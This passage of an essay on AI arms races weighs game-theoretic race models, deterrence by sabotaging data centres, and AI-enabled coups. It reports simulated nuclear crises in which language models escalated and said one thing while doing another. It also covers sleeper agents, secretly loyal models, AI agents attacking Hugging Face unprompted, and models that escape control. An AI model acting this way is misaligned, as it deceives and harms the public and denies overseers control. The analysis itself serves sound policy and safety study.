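The US nuclear arsenal was small at first. According to declassified US government figures, it had 2 weapons at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Early bombs needed trained teams to assemble them, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them.

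Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not let any country that was not a firm ally make or possess atomic weapons. If such a country started to build them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so. In the late 1940s the philosopher and peace campaigner Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb. President Truman did not adopt a policy of preventive war.

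He had practical reasons as well as moral ones. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and the United States had sent most of its troops home. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to seriously hinder its army's advance into western Europe. American intelligence also expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, so the government thought it had more time than it did.

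The United States did not win ordinary disputes through its nuclear monopoly either. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of threatening to bomb Moscow. Weisiger notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, and doubts that a new monopoly would be much more useful in everyday disputes. He adds that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its ample military power.

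Some of the important differences between the bomb and AI favour the fourth premise. Making nine bombs took a year of work in enormous factories, but a company can copy a model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. A bomb is useful only for destruction, so a threat to use it over a small matter is hard to believe. A threat to use AI to switch off a rival's power stations for an hour would be far more credible. Unlike a bomb, AI can also help its holder improve it.

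Other differences make an AI lead less useful. Today's main rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1945. A rival four months behind in AI also has a model that is nearly as good, which it can use to defend its networks and design countermeasures, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb for four years. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore better evidence against a quick victory with *limited* powerful AI than against one with a superintelligence that could disarm a rival without killing anyone.

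### Whether superintelligence would remove the delays

Supporters of going first can answer that Fearon and Weisiger assume factories, armies and governments will keep working at human speed. A superintelligence might run millions of virtual tests, direct the whole effort without a committee, and design robots to build factories. If it made every stage of the hypothetical missile project ten times as fast, the leader would have the missile in about 7 months. The rival, getting the same AI four months later, would have it in about 11.

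The leader is still the only side with the missile for four months, just as when AI sped up only the design. But four months is now more than half the time that a new generation of weapons takes. The rival would also have 7 months to prepare a countermeasure, instead of 50. A defence ministry that needs two years to approve new decoys would be much too late, though a rival that let AI run its defence programme might be in time.

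Aschenbrenner's economic figures make this much less likely within four months. He thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year once robots do most physical work. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year expands by about 9 per cent in four months and takes more than two and a half years to double. At that rate, a lead of several years would be worth a great deal, but a four-month lead would not give the leader a vastly larger arms industry.

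A leader in a hurry would therefore have to rely on methods that need little manufacturing. Aschenbrenner mentions hacking that shuts down enemy forces, a limited number of drones that threaten the rival's leaders, and new biological weapons. The last two are ways to kill people, and would not stop a submarine crew from retaliating. Hacking is more plausible, but it would have to reach systems that the rival has deliberately isolated, and keep them disabled.

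Fearon allows one exception. Decoys and paper codes would not help against an AI that could control the minds of the people in the rival's command system. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. Fearon adds that if we assume AI can do anything physics permits, no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. The more powerful we assume AI to be in order to defend the fourth premise, the more the argument depends on the sixth, which is about trusting the leader.

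Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that rapid progress in software could create a very large lead, though they consider this an open question. A large lead might at least make a war short. Turchin and Denkenberger warn in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that if an AI tried to take over the world for itself, a smaller difference in power between it and the states it attacked could mean a more violent conflict. The same probably applies to a state that attacks with an AI, which could start a war it was unable to finish if its advantage turned out to be large but not decisive.

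### Simulated nuclear crises

Even a reliable military advantage would make the leader safer only if its commanders used it wisely. As fighting gets faster, they may ask AI for advice in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used 21 simulated crises between two nuclear-armed states to test what kind of advice they would get.

Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the national leaders. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, each with a description but no number to show how extreme it was. Occasionally the simulation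 replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced learned of the change.

Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
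|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times a simulated accident had made its choice more extreme. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

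Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 was so cautious in open-ended games that its opponents learned to ignore its threats, but it became far more aggressive as a deadline approached. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it a very cautious adviser.

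We can't infer from the experiment how likely a real government with an AI adviser would be to start a nuclear war. The models were playing a game in which one side won and nobody died, and Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison. The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. There were only 21 games, and newer models may behave differently. But in an earlier study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare language models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

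The effect of deadlines is particularly worrying for a leader that uses AI first for military purposes, because a four-month lead acts as a deadline. Its commanders would know that their advantage was about to expire, and an AI adviser that becomes more aggressive as time runs out might urge them to use that advantage while they still had it.

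## Predicting how rivals will respond

A rival that sees the leader pulling ahead can speed up its own programme, sabotage the leader's data centres, or attack while it still has a chance of winning. The fifth premise is that the leader comes out ahead even after its rivals respond.

### Why racing looks rational

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they use a table to show why it appeals to governments. In the table, two states each choose whether to race or hold back, and a higher number means a better outcome for that state.

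| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | Leader 3, rival 3 | Leader 0, rival 4 |
| **Leader races** | Leader 4, rival 0 | Leader 2, rival 2 |

If the rival holds back, the leader gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the leader gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Someone who accepts these numbers can regret the race and still think it foolish to hold back.

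If the leader in the running example raises its pace by half and the rival immediately does the same, the capability gap stays the same, but the four-month calendar lead falls to about 2.7 months (4/1.5) because the rival covers the gap faster. If the rival takes two months to respond, the leader gains an extra month's worth of progress, and its calendar lead becomes about 3.3 months. In both cases, each generation of AI replaces the last one sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this gives safety researchers less time to work with each generation. In this example, they have a third less time.

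### Three risks of a race

The table assumes that a government would rather win alone than have nobody race. Rendall and colleagues describe three risks that might reverse that preference.

A state that starts an AI race may lose it. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States.

A race could also lead to war. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time in a crisis. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of a launch decision. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could enter a crisis each believing it would win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its command networks.

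Rendall and colleagues consider these two risks familiar from earlier arms races. The new risk is that humans could lose control of the AI altogether. A race takes time and people away from alignment research, makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety, and encourages secrecy. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on the least cautious competitor, since everyone may suffer if that competitor loses control of its AI.

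### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose these risks persuade a government that mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone only 3, while the other numbers stay the same. The best choice now depends on *p*, the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above two thirds.

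Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of situation a *trust dilemma*. Each side wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and wants to race if it doesn't. Mutual restraint and a mutual race can both last, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this assumption undermines the case for racing, because losing control of a system that could overpower any army would be catastrophic, and a rival would have good reason to attack before it was finished. They add that such an advantage probably requires very rapid progress, since rivals could keep up with slow progress or interfere with it. Researchers would also find it hardest to keep control when progress is rapid.

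The amount of trust needed depends on how much better mutual restraint is than winning alone. The table compares the prisoner's dilemma and the changed version with the numbers these writers prefer.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Restraint is best if the chance that the rival holds back is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never best |
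| One judgement changed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Above 67% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 11% |

These percentages are only illustrations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against giving much weight to anything but the order of their numbers, and we can't tell from the order alone whether a government needs to be 11 or 67 per cent confident.

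Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach their version in three steps. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage. After these two steps, racing still ties with holding back if the rival holds back, and beats it if the rival races. Only the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation, gives a state a reason to hold back. A government that doubts those benefits could accept everything else they say and still race.

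### What supporters of racing reply

One reply is that restraint may be riskier than racing even for a government that fears losing control. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which will end either in the same disaster or in Chinese domination. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10 per cent is the lower risk. To change its mind, an agreement would only have to cut the 20 per cent risk to below 10 per cent.

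A 10 per cent risk is still extraordinarily high. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that before the first atomic test, some scientists feared the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A government that accepted a 10 per cent risk would be accepting more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

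Another reply is that the rival may see the situation differently. A trust dilemma needs two states that both prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. If the rival's payoffs are still those in the first table, it will race whatever the leader does, and the leader should race too. Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments are rational, well informed and mainly interested in survival. A ruler who wants conquest or thinks the danger of losing control is a myth does not fit this description.

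Supporters of racing also doubt that either side could check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman answer that the checks don't need to be perfect, since neither side ever needs to be certain that it can trust the other. They also expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would make such a project easier to hide.

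The tables leave out time, because each side chooses once without seeing what the other does. A real leader could hold back, watch its rival and change its mind. If it had a four-month lead, paused for a month and found that the rival had kept going at the old pace, it could restart with a three-month lead. It would have lost something, but much less than the 0 in the table suggests. But if the rival found a way to move five times as fast, it would close the four-month gap in about 24 days, so a monthly check would come too late. Restraint is therefore safer before AI takes over AI research than afterwards.

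### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The case for using powerful AI first depends on how likely China would be to hold back if the United States did. Nobody can observe this likelihood directly, but China's statements and behaviour give some evidence.

The Chinese government has openly wanted to lead in AI since 2017, when its national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told senior party leaders to concentrate on practical applications and on mastering core technologies such as advanced chips. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to win the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The "AI Plus" plan followed in August and set targets for how widely people should use AI. None of these statements names superintelligence as a national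 goal.

Researchers who have looked for signs of a race have mostly not found them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues cite, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that governments were spending little on the most advanced models, researchers were moving between countries, and anyone could download the weights of many leading models. States in a real race would probably spend more, restrict researchers' movement and keep the weights secret. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and wrote that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They rely on other people's assessments and add no new evidence from inside China.

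Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek has long described AGI as its aim. These are company goals rather than government policy, but the government could adopt them. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A state behind in chips would also have good reason to recommend cooperation in public, whatever it was planning.

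On balance, this evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants advanced AI and wide use of it, but had not organised a national race to superintelligence by October 2026. This is weak evidence of what it would do if it saw an intelligence explosion begin in an American laboratory. Chinese companies were only months behind, so the government could start a race from a strong position.

### How a false belief can start a race

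Both governments may prefer mutual restraint and still end up racing. In the version where restraint makes sense only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to reciprocate, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that China would hold back if the United States did. American officials put the figure at 60 per cent, so they race. Chinese officials see the new data centres, conclude that the United States is not holding back, and race as well, so each side gets 2 instead of 4. The Americans take China's racing as proof that they were right, and nobody finds out that China would probably have held back.

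Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race could be self-fulfilling in this way. The mistaken American missile forecast of 1957 had a similar effect.

What American leaders say in public can also affect Chinese estimates. Katzke and Futerman note that China and Russia have clear reason to worry when Amodei writes about military superiority and an "eternal 1991". The White House's talk of "global dominance" gives them another reason. Chinese planners can't safely dismiss such phrases, even if American officials may see them as campaign language.

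Some of the people who promote the idea of a race also benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. An interested party can be right, but officials should look for independent evidence. The American government has also been inconsistent. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

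The United States also loses if it holds back because it wrongly trusts China. It gets 0 instead of 2, which in this version is the same loss as from a race provoked by false suspicion. Supporters of racing would say that these numbers understate the danger of misplaced trust, because a country can recover from an unnecessary race but perhaps not from foreign domination. Opponents would answer that a race could lead to human extinction, which is also irreversible.

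### How close races reduce safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut safety precautions to finish first. A two-team version is simple enough to work out by hand.

Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability *minus* safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds a safe victory by another team. It values that victory at 1, the same as its own, if enmity is 0, at 0.5 if enmity is 0.5, and at 0, the same as a disaster, if enmity is 1.

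Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, letting it win is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, to the follower. If the follower instead cuts its own safety to just under 0.3, it finishes first, which is worth almost 0.3, so it will do that. If the leader chooses 0.4, letting it win is worth 0.2 to the follower. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to just below 0.2, so it gains nothing by trying. The highest safety level the leader can choose without the follower overtaking it is therefore 0.4.

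In general, if the leader's safety level is *s*, the lead is *d* and enmity is *e*, the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win and almost *s* − *d* by overtaking. It has no reason to overtake unless *s* is higher than *d*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety level at *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

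Only the follower's enmity matters here. If a leader threatens its rival, the rival becomes more willing to take risks to avoid losing, so the leader may have to reduce its own precautions. This supports the "carrot" in Amodei's plan and Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits, provided that the rival hears the offer early and believes it.

Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams can also increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. With more teams, the gap between the best and the second best is usually smaller. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Most are probably too far behind to affect the leader, but the other leading American laboratories are close enough to do so.

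*Racing to the precipice* shows that more information can increase the danger. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, because at that level the extra risk of disaster from a small further cut cancels out the better chance of winning. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third. The average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because teams that discover they are nearly level give up almost all their precautions.

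In a trust dilemma, checking on the other side makes restraint easier because it shows whether the rival is racing at all. The information in this model shows how close the rival is in a race that nobody can leave, so it can have the opposite effect. Inspectors would build trust by confirming that a data centre was running only ordinary services, but they might cause the leader to panic if they also reported that the rival's best model was two weeks behind.

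The model is very simple. Its units don't correspond to months, so we can't work out a safety level for the running example. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack suggests that too little caution can also slow a team down. The model also leaves out the possibility that the loser attacks the winner.

### Why a rival might attack first

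A rival that expects to fall permanently behind might prefer war now to defeat later. Katzke and Futerman call superintelligence an existential threat to such a state, because it could make the state's nuclear weapons useless. They also see a dilemma for the leading state. If foreign spies can steal its work, it gains little by racing, but if they can't, its rivals may decide that only an attack will stop it.

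The leader could avoid this danger in three situations, but none would help it much. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the leader would have no reason to race either. The leader might keep its progress secret, which would be difficult for a project that uses so much electricity and so many chips. Or its rivals might hope to win the race themselves, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

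In an invented example, a rival deciding whether to attack counts foreign domination as a loss of 100 and a limited war as a loss of 30. If an attack is certain to stop the leader's project, the rival does better by attacking once it thinks domination is otherwise more than 30 per cent likely. If the attack has only an even chance of success, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. A leader could therefore reduce the danger of attack by spreading its work over several sites, or by convincing the rival that it does not intend to dominate anyone. The loss from war is the hardest number to estimate, because a war that begins with strikes on data centres might not stay limited.

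Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and many politicians dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk if the other's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger, since it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

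Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. This shows that people find military conflict a natural response when they know from the rules how much is at stake. Real governments would be far less certain of the stakes and would have much more to lose.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They want the fear of attack to create stability, through what they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to strike first. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because it expects its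 rivals to sabotage the project.

The sabotage could take several forms, each more serious than the last:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training data or model weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that serve a data centre.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
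5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this situation, because sabotage is much easier than protection. No current defence can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The data centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

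Even minor sabotage could greatly reduce a four-month lead. If hackers secretly ruined a two-month training run, half the lead would be gone. The leader might not realise it had been attacked, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. This makes secret sabotage attractive but weakens it as a deterrent, since a leader that mistakes an attack for a software fault won't learn to fear another one.

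The first of the proposal's three main difficulties is that states may not be able to see what their rivals are building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much AI progress comes from better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on one large site. A state might miss the project that mattered, or bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a secret model there. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was building a dangerous model, but they admit that this is speculative.

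A second difficulty is where to draw the red line. AI improves gradually, without an event as clear as a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research in which AI only assists people. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads suggest that the transition may be gradual. A rival might draw the line where AI leads half of the research, while the leader draws it at full autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance which responses would follow which actions, and to leave ordinary AI services alone. They also list the choice of thresholds among the problems that have no clean technical solution.

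The most serious difficulty is escalation. If AI helps companies to protect their networks and detect spies, hacking may stop working, and missiles would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, to build data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. That treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew so that it could build such defences. A state that thought it was close to superintelligence would have a much stronger reason to withdraw from an agreement on data centres.

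Threats may also provoke the response they are meant to prevent, as they often did in Payne's simulated crises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states might train their AI to watch and fight rival powers, which could make it more inclined to seek power for itself. They remain undecided about MAIM because both it and a race increase the risk of nuclear war, and they can't tell which increases it more. They agree with its proponents that it could delay a race but not prevent one for ever. As algorithms improve, developers will eventually need fewer chips, and rivals will have no obvious data centre to attack.

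AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, as AISI's tests showed, so more states could now afford to attack a data centre, including some that have never taken part in talks about nuclear weapons. The same models can help defenders find weaknesses, and it is not yet clear which side will benefit more.

The attack on Hugging Face also showed that AI can do things that look like sabotage without anyone ordering it to, and that its developer may not notice for days. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese data centre in the same way, Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether the United States had begun sabotaging their AI programme. They would find an American denial hard to believe, and the Americans themselves might not know for the first few days whether it was true.

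## Checking whether the people in charge could use it to seize power

The leader's own citizens also have to decide whether to trust it. An AI that could overpower a foreign army might help the people who control it gain or keep political control without lawful authority (a *power grab*). The sixth premise is that the leader would not do this, or that somebody could stop it.

### Why rulers need other people

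In March 1920, troops opposed to Germany's elected government occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down transport and electricity. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital, but he could not govern without officials and workers, and he gave up within a week.

A refusal can matter even when it doesn't stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and then his deputy resigned instead. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations showed the public what Nixon was doing, and he left office ten months later.

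Suppose a ruler needs 100 people to carry out an unlawful order, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the ruler needs only five people, the chance that all of them comply rises to about 77 per cent, even though each person is still as likely to refuse.

These invented figures assume that one refusal ruins the plan, which is often untrue. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These small groups succeeded because the rest of each army didn't stop them. A plotter therefore needs a few people to act and many more to stand aside, and AI could reduce both numbers.

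Unlike a hundred soldiers, a hundred copies of one AI model will usually respond to the same order in the same way. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, there is still a 95 per cent chance that all the copies obey. But if the model reliably refuses, none of the copies will help the ruler. Whether they obey would therefore depend a lot on how a few people had trained the model.

### Three dangers

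Davidson and colleagues write about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, political strategy and other skills useful for taking power. They also assume that robots can replace soldiers. They see three dangers in such AI.

One risk is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A president has ordinary reasons to prefer staff who do as they are told, and a commander-in-chief can lawfully expect soldiers to obey. An army in a hurry might train its robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding what they should do when the two conflict.

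Another danger is a *hidden loyalty*, which makes a model serve one person while it appears to serve its users. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal appears in their input. A hidden loyalty would have to be much more flexible, because the model would need to further that person's interests in situations its trainers hadn't foreseen. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put one into a leading model unnoticed because of the amount of technical work involved, but AI that could do this work would remove that obstacle.

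The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people can use much better AI than anyone else. They might use it to plan election campaigns, find legal loopholes or break into government networks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. They also concede that extra AI workers may help less in politics than in research, since a senator, for example, can meet only so many lobbyists.

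### How a head of government might do it

An elected president might respond to a foreign threat by putting the country's AI development under one agency. Only he and a few officials would be allowed to use the agency's best models, and ministries would replace departing staff with AI that gives priority to his instructions.

The tax office used to have only enough inspectors to examine one return in a hundred. With AI, it can examine them all, and the president's advisers choose which offenders to prosecute. Many of his opponents have broken some minor rule, so he can ruin them without inventing a charge. His party wins the next election easily. When the legislature finally objects, he declares an emergency and orders automated army units to keep its members out of the building. Some human officers refuse to take part, but the units can operate without them.

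Political scientists call the early stage of this process *backsliding*, the gradual removal of checks on a head of government. It happened in Venezuela and Hungary without advanced AI. AI lets the head of government continue after the officials, judges' staff and police who used to slow the process have resigned or been replaced.

Once in power, the president could replace his remaining allies too. He would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous if the state's money came from taxes on AI companies, and a general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. Kapp's opponents had leverage because the state needed both their taxes and their work.

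### How a company's leadership might do it

A chief executive starts with no army or police, but she has a great deal of authority inside the company. Suppose she asks for unmonitored access to its best model because, she says, monitoring slows her down. As AI takes over the research, fewer employees see how the company trains its models. She tells the AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to her, and each generation passes that loyalty to its successor.

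The company then sells its models to ministries and arms manufacturers. The army tests its new weapons thoroughly, but the company's research models have had the hidden loyalty for years. Those models have helped the weapons pass the tests, so part of the army will obey her if she ever gives the order.

Her plan would work only if the loyalty survived every round of retraining, auditors missed it, and the army relied heavily on one supplier. This makes her plan harder than the president's, but there would also be fewer public signs that anything was wrong.

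In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, ranks the Chinese government as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but he thinks AI could get round these because it needs so few operators. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button".

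Amodei writes that AI companies have data centres, expertise and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could "brainwash" through their products. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of the other steps towards an AI dictatorship would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. Amodei has an interest in how people judge AI companies, and he places them last of the four. But he also proposes that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda.

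He would forbid governments from using mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and would allow them to use autonomous weapons only with great caution. He doubts that existing law is enough. For example, an American government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could infer citizens' loyalties from the recordings.

### How going first concentrates access

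A leader that uses its AI first for research and defence has a good reason for each step that narrows access. Guarding the model weights against spies means giving fewer employees access to them. Keeping the best model for internal research means customers and independent experts can't use it. When AI replaces researchers, fewer people inside the company need access, and military work brings official secrecy. The best AI may end up available only to a few executives and officials.

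Suppose the leader in the running example is making progress at five times the old pace and gives outsiders each model after three months. An auditor who relies on the released model then has tools that trail the leader's by as much progress as used to take 15 months. At the old pace, the same delay would have put the auditor only three months behind.

The gap could be larger. Davidson and colleagues cite one researcher's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone brings three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. That much progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. By its own measurements, Anthropic had not fully automated its AI research in 2026.

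A single national project would make theft harder and stop a country's companies from racing one another. But it would leave no independent developer with comparable AI to examine the project's models. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

The argument for going first can give a leader a motive to seize power. Someone who believes that a worse ruler will otherwise control superintelligence may see an election as an unacceptable risk. Davidson and colleagues list the belief that holding back would lead to catastrophe as a possible motive for a coup, alongside ambition and ideology, but they don't estimate how many leaders would act on any of these. Even if the current leader is trustworthy, a later president or chief executive who inherits the AI may not be.

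### Whether a more obedient AI is easier to misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligning AI successfully can make this problem worse, because a holder can't use an unreliable AI for a long, complicated plan. The tax inspectors are useful to the president, and the research models to the chief executive, only because they follow instructions.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is logically necessary. Much depends on whose goals the AI follows. An AI that gives proper weight to the interests of everyone its actions affect has no excluded group to exploit, whereas one that serves only its developer can treat everyone else's interests as irrelevant.

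A developer can use the same techniques for either purpose. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If those people reward loyalty to the chief executive, the model will learn to be loyal to the chief executive. A small amount of further training can also undo earlier safety training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the inventors of constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which an AI does the comparing, as admitting that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

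The trade-off also appears in *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or change its goals. Safety researchers want this because a model with the wrong goals might otherwise resist correction. But a new holder can give bad goals to a model that accepts any correction. A model that resists misuse firmly enough to stop its holder may also resist legitimate changes. A developer could also end up with a model that obeys orders to help in a coup and later escapes control.

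A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Davidson and colleagues' work, suggested that a person who uses AI to seize power would give an AI with goals of its own an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself. The person can't easily have other people supervise the AI, the reader argued, because they might oppose the coup.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider several ways out:

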